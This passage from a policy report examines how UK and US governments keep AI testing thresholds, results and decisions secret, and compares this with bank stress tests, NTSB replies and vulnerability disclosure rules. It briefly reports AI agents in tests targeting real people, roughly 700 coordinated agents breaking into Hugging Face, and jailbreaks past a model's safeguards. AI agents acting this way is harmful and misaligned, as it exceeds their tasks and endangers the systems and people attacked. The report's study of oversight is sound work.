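Officials also want to judge each case on its merits. In August, Narayan said the government would "look at" compulsory testing if regulation seemed the right mechanism, but didn't want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In January, a minister told the Lords that the government would back regulators to "act decisively when required", according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. Neither minister said what would make action necessary.

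Governments have a reasonable case for not saying in advance how they would respond to a test result. A test score measures only part of the risk, and a threshold that looks sensible when it is published may look wrong within months. Officials would then have to enforce a bad rule or openly break it.

Officials' wish to keep their freedom to decide is a reason to avoid automatic rules, but a government can still publish who will decide, what they will consider and what options they have. It is also a poor reason to stay silent after a decision, because by then officials have already used that freedom. They might worry that published reasons would limit their choices next time, when another company demands the same treatment. But most people want a government to treat similar cases alike, and published reasons make it easier to check whether it does.

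Commitments also carry legal and political risks. In English law, a clear promise from a public body can create a "legitimate expectation" that courts will sometimes enforce. If ministers promised to seek a delay for every model above a threshold, campaigners could sue when they failed to do so, and a company could complain when they sought to delay a model below it. A government that publishes an alarming result and does nothing will also get the blame if something goes wrong.

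American officials have been careful about their wording. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that it doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the story. These accounts could both be accurate if choosing the early users doesn't count as approving the release. Officials also have a legal reason to avoid the word "approval", because their own executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

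Fear of being challenged is the reason that applies most directly to thresholds, responses and decisions, and the hardest to defend. Governments have good grounds to stay quiet during a negotiation or a court case, but only until it ends. At other times, avoiding challenges mainly benefits the officials who might lose them.

UK AISI's handling of its own failure is a counterexample. After AI agents in its tests targeted real people, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make security changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains what it changed and why.

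Security concerns did not stop the institute, a government body, from publishing its decision, its reasons and the conditions for reversing the decision, even though the subject was sensitive and embarrassing. Explaining this decision was easier than explaining a restriction on a company, because the institute was deciding about its own work.

### There may be no policy to publish

All these arguments assume that the government has a policy to hide, but the British government may not have one. In 2024 it said it would put the testing body on a statutory footing, but that November a minister told senior lawmakers that voluntary testing could continue (Hersey, 2024, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). Two years later, the testing body still has no statutory footing.

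At the hearing in February 2026, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. Narayan's main example was a law that sets conditions for automated decision-making, and he said most other regulators check compliance afterwards. When another member asked about gaps in AI regulation, Narayan said he hadn't seen a single review covering all of them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

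Ministers were no more specific later in the year. In June, a peer asked whether the institute would develop "red lines" for AI systems used in Britain, and the minister talked about the institute's early access to models and the government's work with regulators (Westminster Brief transcript). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government rejected a proposed ban but was "exploring" targeted action. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Its announcement included no threshold or description of what Britain would do if a model crossed one.

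The government seems not to have decided how it would respond. But one of the four departments that Narayan named may have a classified plan, and outsiders can't tell whether one does.

This explanation applies less to the United States, because the White House has finished a framework that it won't publish. But part of the policy may still not exist, since no rule for what happens after a bad test result is publicly known.

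A government that has no policy can say so. Telling Parliament that Britain has no threshold for AI and no power to stop a release would reveal little to a hostile state, which could work out most of it from public laws. The admission would be embarrassing, but Parliament would know what it might need to legislate on.

### How far each reason reaches

The table shows which kinds of secrecy each reason can justify or explain.

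| Reason | Methods | Results | Thresholds | Possible responses | Decision and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details could help attackers | Often | Some, until developers fix the flaws | Only if they reveal a weakness or a step in an attack | Rarely | Only until developers fix the flaws |
| Developers or models could cheat | Yes | Rarely | Partly, if tied to a known test | No | No |
| Companies have secrets | If they reveal how a product works | Yes, often only until launch | No | No | Some details |
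| Companies might withdraw access | Rarely | Yes | If crossing one could lead to a ban | If they include a ban | If it embarrasses a company |
| Officials want freedom to judge | No | No | If they trigger action automatically | Partly | No |
| Commitments create exposure | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mostly for the government's benefit |
| No policy exists | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody made a decision |

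The case for secrecy is strongest for methods and weakest for the range of possible responses. A government's legal powers are already in its statutes, so publishing a list of them would reveal little new. Covert action, for example against a foreign group that had stolen a model, would be a reasonable exception.

### Does ambiguity deter developers?

Some people might defend silence as useful in itself. Developers who know that the government acts at 25% can go up to 24%, but if they don't know the threshold, they may stay well below it.

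This works only if developers believe that the government might act and that making a model safer would reduce the chance that it does. Suppose, for illustration, that another month of work on safeguards would cost a company $20 million and a forced shutdown would cost it $200 million. The work would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of a shutdown by more than ten percentage points.

In Britain, the chance of a forced shutdown is probably close to zero whatever the developer does, because ministers haven't identified a power to order one. Ambiguity about the threshold can't raise that chance much. In the United States, the risk is real, but a developer would struggle to work out how to reduce it. The dispute over Fable 5 involved a jailbreak, a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's behaviour in a few hours of phone calls, so a rival might reasonably decide to spend the $20 million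 on better relations with Washington.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls Washington's volatile politics "anything but reassuring" to AI companies and describes Anthropic as a public example of what the US government can do. Making an example of one company can influence others, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown. But any such influence came from the shutdown itself, which OpenAI had seen. Keeping the reasons secret only made it harder to know how to avoid another one. OpenAI's cooperation also isn't evidence that the pressure made its model safer, since nobody reported a finding that the company had to fix.

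When a government doesn't explain its actions, other governments also have to guess at its reasons. In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, one British peer complained four days after the shutdown that the White House had gone from no AI regulation to "100% control". Another thought it had simply responded to security flaws with the laws available, and saw no "sinister or hidden agenda". The US government had not published an explanation that could settle the disagreement.

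Ambiguity is most useful against a developer that wants to get as close to the limit as possible, or to hide what its model can do. Keeping the test questions secret already makes that harder. For a company that wants to comply, not knowing whom to contact or what officials will look for is just an obstacle, as some American companies found after the White House finished its framework.

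## What can legislators, courts and the public check?

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress, British MPs and the American non-profit Protect Democracy asked their governments about the oversight of frontier models. The longest dispute was over the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. Protect Democracy sued for the framework, and on 30 October the government refused to disclose any of it.

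### Questions from Congress

On 26 June, less than three weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt to CAISI's public reports, Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

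Budd's request was mild. He didn't ask why officials had ordered the halt or when it would end, and he set no deadline for an answer. CAISI published its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 three weeks later, but nobody has reported a connection between his letter and the publication.

On 3 August, senators wrote to six senior officials about access to AI models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a framework based on statute.

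Ten days later, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that CAISI had no permanent leader and had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The second complaint was fair, because CAISI was instructed in 2025 to look for hostile influence in foreign systems. Khanna could spot the omission by comparing the new reports with earlier ones, which had covered censorship. CAISI has no recent series of reports on American models, so outsiders could not spot a similar omission there.

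None of these letters compels an answer. In the House, the majority party controls the committees and their subpoenas. In an August letter to Kratsios about a different programme, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that they "lack the ability to compel you to be forthright". In September, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won back the chamber, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

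In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), some members of Congress instead urged the speaker of the House to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Such hearings could establish what the models had done, but company executives can't explain why officials acted or failed to act.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It also requested similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

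Three weeks later, no agency had released any records. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the requests, and it said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secret rules disable the usual checks on government, because Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". Its best example is GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and a senior official had said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress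 therefore had to decide whether to renew a law for a programme that the White House had described only in a short press release.

The complaint also argues that time matters. Companies release new models every few weeks, so by the time an ordinary lawsuit ends, officials will have applied the rules to several of them. Protect Democracy said it wasn't seeking classified information and left the classified benchmark and thresholds out of its requests.

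On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking President Trump to publish the framework. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed it, according to Semafor.

The White House science office released the first records within two weeks of the lawsuit, but almost all of the text on the 132 pages was blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the records showed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions.

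On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

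| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, and the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is probably its strongest ground, because judges tend to defer to officials on such questions. But it applies only to records that officials have properly classified. On 3 August a White House official had implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, saying that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The court would need to know whether the document was classified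 later or the White House official had spoken loosely.

The other grounds vary in strength:

- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects what companies tell the government about threats and defences. It is hard to see how it covers rules that officials wrote themselves.
- Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government says the names of trusted partners come from companies' private customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold the names.
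- Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as legal advice, communications with the president and discussion before a decision. It suits the draft order much better than it suits a finished framework that officials had already shown to companies.

According to Bot Mutiny, the index shows that officials were writing to AI companies to identify the partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and that they started more than a month before the framework was finished. In July, a White House official had told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. That may be true, but officials were apparently clearing which customers could get early access. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and its only record on legal authority is a draft written nine days before the president signed the final order.

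The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement in September. That agreement may have covered only the scope and timing of the response, since Protect Democracy's lead counsel had told Marcus she expected a deal on "a production schedule".

By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can read the withheld pages in private before deciding, and judges don't always accept the government's reasons. On 14 October, a judge rejected part of the tax authority's case for withholding records about its AI models, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. That case involved a different exemption and no national security claim, so it is only mildly encouraging for Protect Democracy.

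The refusal took twelve weeks, which is quick by current standards. Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports a record backlog of FOIA requests. At the Department of Education, even a simple request takes an average of 171 days. Few people who want to know about a model's release can wait that long or afford to sue.

Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would not get test results or the reasons for any decision about a model, because the four categories include neither. It would learn what the rules were, and perhaps who got early access, but not whether officials had followed the rules.

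### Letters from British committees

British MPs' exchange with their government was less hostile, though sometimes slow. In July, the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet UK AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The institute didn't confirm until early September, and then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. The chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the director on 7 September that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The committee wanted a reply by 15 September.

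The delay shows how little power a committee has over UK AISI. No statute requires the institute to report to Parliament, and civil servants who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their minister. The delay probably wasn't an attempt to hide a test result, since the inquiry is mainly about business and jobs, and the government had moved the institute to the Cabinet Office over the summer.

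On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, what rules required companies to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked how confident the government was in developers' own pre-release tests. She set a deadline of 18 September and said she intended to publish the answer.

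Onwurah also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, and had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before letting Clifford keep the chair. ARIA doesn't test models for the government, and Onwurah doesn't allege in the letter that the appointment affected any decision about a model. But outsiders have no good way to rule out that kind of influence when ministers don't explain why they treat a company as they do.

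The Treasury Committee got its answers faster. Its chair, Meg Hillier, wrote about frontier AI to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the governor of the Bank of England on 25 June. The governor replied two weeks later, agreeing that frontier AI posed cybersecurity risks and referring the committee to the Bank's latest report on financial stability (Bailey, 2026). The NCSC replied on 16 July (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The public could not read the NCSC's reply until 2 September, when the committee published it with Hillier's letter, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (Treasury Committee, 2026).

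Three committees wrote to different parts of the state about different aspects of the problem. Individual MPs and peers, rather than the committees, asked directly what ministers would do about a dangerous finding, and they got only general answers.

### CAISI's distance from the White House

Outsiders who want to check a government's response also need to trust the finding behind it. In November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, reported that officials at CAISI had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that someone could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry.

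The story contains no example of an altered finding. CAISI was also never independent the way a court is, because it sits inside the Commerce Department. Its leadership was already vulnerable to politics. Khanna notes in his letter that Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days, and that many people blame the administration's hostility towards his former employer.

Others told the Associated Press that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, because test results have to reach someone with authority, and sending them directly to the White House takes fewer steps than going through the Commerce Department. Officials might then be less likely to overlook a finding, though they might also have more opportunity to soften it.

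There is less evidence that CAISI's funding has increased. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios made that point at a House hearing in January, and that Representative Jay Obernolte suggested CAISI needed close to $100 million a year. In November its allocation was still $10 million.

Closeness and silence together are more worrying than either alone, because if CAISI still published regular reports on American models, outside researchers could repeat some of the tests and notice a result that seemed too favorable. An informal arrangement may also leave fewer records. Some White House offices aren't subject to freedom-of-information requests, and the Associated Press didn't identify the office in this case.

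### What outsiders can and can't establish

In the United States, people outside government have almost no way to tell whether officials ignored a finding about an American model. They don't see the finding, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't require officials to announce what they did about it.

The public can check a little more in Britain. It knows that UK AISI got past some of Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that ministers responded with advice to companies and regulators. A peer could use this to argue that the response was too weak, but couldn't tell from it whether ministers considered asking Anthropic for a delay and decided against it, or whether nobody raised the idea.

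It is also hard to check whether the US government treated companies alike. In June it ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models but asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. There could be good reasons for this: Fable 5 might have been more dangerous, or Anthropic might have been less cooperative, as officials claim. To find out, someone would have to compare both models' results on the same test and see how officials chose each company's trusted partners, but the benchmark is classified and the government is withholding the correspondence about partners.

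Protect Democracy warns in its complaint of possible "undue influence, favoritism" in choosing who gets early access. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for the group, adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. This claim has some support. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, and that no credible threat justified the label, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1, The Next Web reported. Neither ruling was about the June order. It is reasonable to suspect unequal treatment, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

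The California case also shows that a judge can examine the basis for a national security claim if a company sues and the case lasts long enough. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, and Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit when they ended, so the government never had to defend its evidence in court. British courts have had even less to examine, because ministers have mostly given advice.

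A week after the Fable 5 order, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) complained that there was "no neutral way to settle" whether the model was too dangerous to sell. Enough facts have since come out for an outsider to form a view about whether Amazon's jailbreak justified the shutdown. Only the evaluations that four House members requested in June could show whether officials knew of something worse.

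### Relying on companies and on Washington

Companies have sometimes explained themselves better than governments have. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, about six weeks after it happened. The same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and some 700 had joined the attack. In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts these disclosures with the US government's secrecy. The comparison is fair, because the government has published nothing nearly as detailed about any of its own decisions on frontier models.

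But OpenAI chose to invite the two groups, and another company could refuse. According to the complaint, two leading developers are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a strong reason to present their models as safe.

Allied governments have a similar problem. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get details of the framework, so allies had to guess how the administration would apply it. Yet an American decision can cut off their hospitals and banks from AI models overnight. In July, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the restrictions on AI models had shown that even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

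Britain is better placed than most allies because UK AISI can test models itself. In their April letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the institute gives the government an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what AI can do. The institute reduces the government's dependence on companies' claims, but it can't tell ministers why the US government restricted a model.

### Oversight in private

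A government could argue that the public doesn't need to see test results or the files behind its decisions, as long as someone trustworthy does. Legislators on intelligence committees can read classified results, and inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American departments, can examine the files. Democracies oversee their intelligence agencies in much the same way, and this approach would suit details that are dangerous to publish, such as jailbreak methods.

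The United States and Britain already have the necessary oversight bodies. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department and the Treasury have inspectors general. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, including the NCSC. UK AISI isn't an intelligence agency, so the committee could examine its work only if the agreement that sets the committee's wider remit covers that work.

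There is little public sign that any of these bodies has taken on the job. No inspector general is publicly known to have reviewed the Fable 5 order. The senators who wrote in August were willing to receive part of their answer in secret. When members of Congress arranged a closed briefing on AI in September, the reported speakers were three outside experts, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, none of whom runs the government's review. The intelligence committees may have had unannounced briefings, but these can't reassure a public that doesn't know about them.

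Private oversight would also work better for some questions than for others. A cleared committee could find out whether the Commerce Department had a real evaluation before it restricted Fable 5, and could tell the public yes or no without revealing the contents. Such a committee would do much less for a small developer that wants to know the rules, or for a bank that wants to know why it wasn't chosen as a trusted partner, because both need to see the rules themselves.

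The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and usually publishes its reports, could in principle examine the files and the rules. In its November investigation of chatbots, it tested the companies' products but did not examine the government's decisions about them.

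## Could responses be published safely?

Some American bodies already publish how a test or an investigation leads to an official response, even when trade secrets or national security are involved. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a public formula to turn bank stress tests into capital requirements. Transport officials must reply publicly to accident investigators' recommendations. The government also publishes its criteria for keeping newly discovered software flaws secret, though not its decisions on particular flaws. All of these systems would need changes to work for AI models.

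### Bank stress tests

Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed) estimates how large banks would cope with an imaginary recession. In the scenario for the 2026 test of 32 banks, announced in February, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The results normally help determine how much capital each bank must have. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The Fed measures it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

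Every large bank needs capital of at least 4.5%, plus a "stress capital buffer", plus a surcharge if it is one of the eight American banks that matter most to the global financial system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) contains the formula for the buffer, which the Fed still uses:

Buffer = capital ratio before the test − lowest ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends (as a share of weighted assets), or 2.5% if that is higher

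Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9.2% in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 12 − 9.2 + 0.5 = 3.3%, so it needs 7.8% in total if it pays no surcharge. If the ratio had fallen only to 10.8%, the sum would be 1.7%, so the 2.5% minimum would apply and the bank would need 7%. For a bank with $500 billion of weighted assets, the worse result means holding another $4 billion of capital.

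Anyone can look up the real figures. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists Citigroup's capital requirement as 11.6%, made up of the 4.5% minimum, a 3.6% buffer and a 3.5% surcharge. The rules also require the Fed to explain the test results to each bank, which then has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider.

The system has been hard to keep up to date. In February the Fed froze the buffers until 2027 so that it could first take public comments on its models. One governor, Barr (2026), voted against the freeze and argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that opening the models to comment had made the tests stagnate and left the buffers at "outdated levels". The Fed's own table supports his second point, since eight banks still have buffers based on their 2024 results.

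Banks had pushed for more openness. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024 for a greater say in the tests, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that on 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to seek comments on scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028. The Levy Economics Institute warns in *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) that averaging will slow the Fed's response when risks are rising. It also argues that the scenarios leave out a recession in which interest rates stay high, a danger the Fed can miss even if it follows its formula perfectly.

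The graded response is the most useful part of this system for AI. A bank that does slightly worse has to hold slightly more capital, so the result is rarely a simple pass or fail. A government could publish a similar scale of responses for models. The mildest would be to repair a safeguard and repeat the test, the next would be release to trusted partners only, and the strongest would be a request for delay. The government could also copy the right to an explanation and a quick appeal.

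The Fed's arithmetic is harder to copy for AI. The Fed can convert a loss in the test directly into a required buffer because it measures both as a percentage of assets. Nobody has a comparable way to convert 3 successful attacks in 10 attempts into a number of weeks' delay. Consulting on the details of each test would also be riskier, because a developer could train its model on the published tasks. A freeze like the Fed's would do more damage in AI, because models' abilities can change a lot within months.

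### Accident investigators and the duty to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. Like UK AISI, it can't order anyone to follow its advice. But the U.S. Code requires the secretary of transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the NTSB sends. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it won't. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the reply in a free online database.

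The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB marks as urgent. The law also requires a yearly report to Congress on recommendations about airlines, including any that the department refused and any deadlines it missed.

The NTSB then grades the replies. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that a recommendation stays "open" until the recipient has done enough, and that the usual grades are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board issued 131 recommendations in 2025. That year it also closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, many of them from earlier years, so the figures don't show how often recipients follow its advice.

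One case from the database shows the system working, though slowly. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. A missing lock ring had let part of the flight controls come apart. The NTSB made recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, which changed its manual so that mechanics fit a new ring whenever they repair or take apart that part. The board closed the recommendation in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

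A duty to reply would suit UK AISI because it doesn't require a power to block anything. After its testers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the institute could have recommended that ministers ask Anthropic to wait until testing was complete. Ministers could still have refused, but they would have had to explain why. Parliament would then know whether they had considered a delay, which it doesn't know now.

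The deadlines would have to be much shorter than the NTSB's. The US government imposed and lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 within 18 days, so even the NTSB's urgent deadline would have been too long. A plane crash is already public, but a recommendation about an unrepaired jailbreak could alert attackers to it, so publication also needs more care. The recommendation and reply could go to a parliamentary committee at once and to the public after the repair.

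Independence is harder to arrange. The NTSB is separate from the department it advises, while UK AISI and CAISI are each part of a government department. If every recommendation forced a minister to answer in public, the minister's own staff might make fewer of them. A law requiring replies would therefore also need to protect the testers' right to decide what they recommend.

### Secret flaws, public criteria

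When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can either tell the maker, who can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret so that spies or police can use it. Agencies weigh these options in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the NSA acts as secretariat.

The White House published its rules for deciding whether to disclose security flaws in November 2017, after critics accused the government of hoarding flaws that attackers later exploited, according to Inside Privacy. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that welcomed the release, noted that officials must also consider privacy, the economy and international relations.

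The decisions stay secret, but Congress gets some information about them. By law, the director of national intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they disclosed to each maker. The public gets a short appendix. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had reconsidered from earlier years. The government doesn't know how many of the 39 the makers have fixed.

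Senator Ron Wyden made these figures public, the first of their kind, by releasing the appendix, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The number of flaws submitted goes into the classified report, so outsiders can't work out what share the government kept. Agencies can also leave some flaws out of the review.

This system is the best counterexample to the claim that criteria for dangerous technology have to be secret. Few subjects are more sensitive than the flaws American spies use to break into computers, yet the government publishes how it decides what to do with them. It could also publish the factors it weighs when it reviews an AI model and still classify the test itself. Each year, it could easily report how many models officials reviewed, how many they designated as covered frontier models, and how often they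 asked for a delay.

Public criteria wouldn't be enough for AI, though. In the flaws process, the government decides what to do with its own secrets, and a software maker that never hears about a flaw doesn't know it has anything to appeal. When a government restricts a model, it takes a product away from a company and its customers, who have a much stronger claim to an explanation. The public criteria also haven't let outsiders check whether officials really favour disclosure, and outsiders would have the same problem if a government copied the system exactly for AI.

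### Outside assessors for the American review

A plan from October 2026 aims to fix the American pre-release review while keeping it voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also notes that there are no established criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether an organisation should qualify.

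Under the plan, the Defense Department would choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment. NIST would also consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

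The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but argues that these centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. That should shorten the preparations, though each assessment would still need people and computing power. The executive order gives the government at most 30 days with a model, and UK AISI's deepest tests have taken several weeks, so the assessors would probably have to check the benchmark in advance and examine only the difficult cases during a review.

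The centres have an advantage over auditors hired by AI developers because they don't depend on the companies for money, but they do depend on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose who checks one of its own agencies. The assessors could still catch technical errors, but they might be less willing to challenge a decision that senior officials badly wanted. Letting NIST or a congressional body choose the assessors would reduce this problem.

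The criteria for trusted partners look like the easier half of the plan, because they would reveal nothing about how to attack a model. Publishing them might also have prevented part of the argument over the South Korean company on Anthropic's list. A hospital or bank that officials turned down could at least see which requirement it had failed. Officials would need some discretion to exclude an organisation because of secret intelligence, but they could include that exception in the published criteria.

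### Who should grade a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable 5 went on longer partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale that it is developing with other companies. It covers only cyber jailbreaks and runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

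Assessors add up scores for four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many kinds of attack it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick repair, but they can't lower it.

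Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets a 0 overall without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could have would rate as severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

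This makes sense for Log4Shell, since defenders have the scanners too. It is less convincing when the existing tools are other AI models. If several rival models can already write an exploit, a jailbreak that gets one more model to write it scores low, even if most of the exploit's likely targets are still unprotected. Scores could fall over time while the danger to those targets stayed the same.

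The rule could also lead someone to miss the central question in the Fable 5 case, which was what else the technique could unlock. Anthropic said weaker models could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, so someone who scored only that demonstration might put the capability gain at zero and not look further.

A rival proposal from CNAS deals with this better. CAISI and the NSA would run a permanent process to collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from several developers. The proposal's severity scale also includes whether a jailbreak works for long tasks or only for single questions, which Anthropic's four measures don't cover directly. The government's response would depend on the severity, ranging from a repair to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. A published scale of responses like this could use the levels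 in Anthropic's draft, although the draft wasn't meant to determine the government's response.

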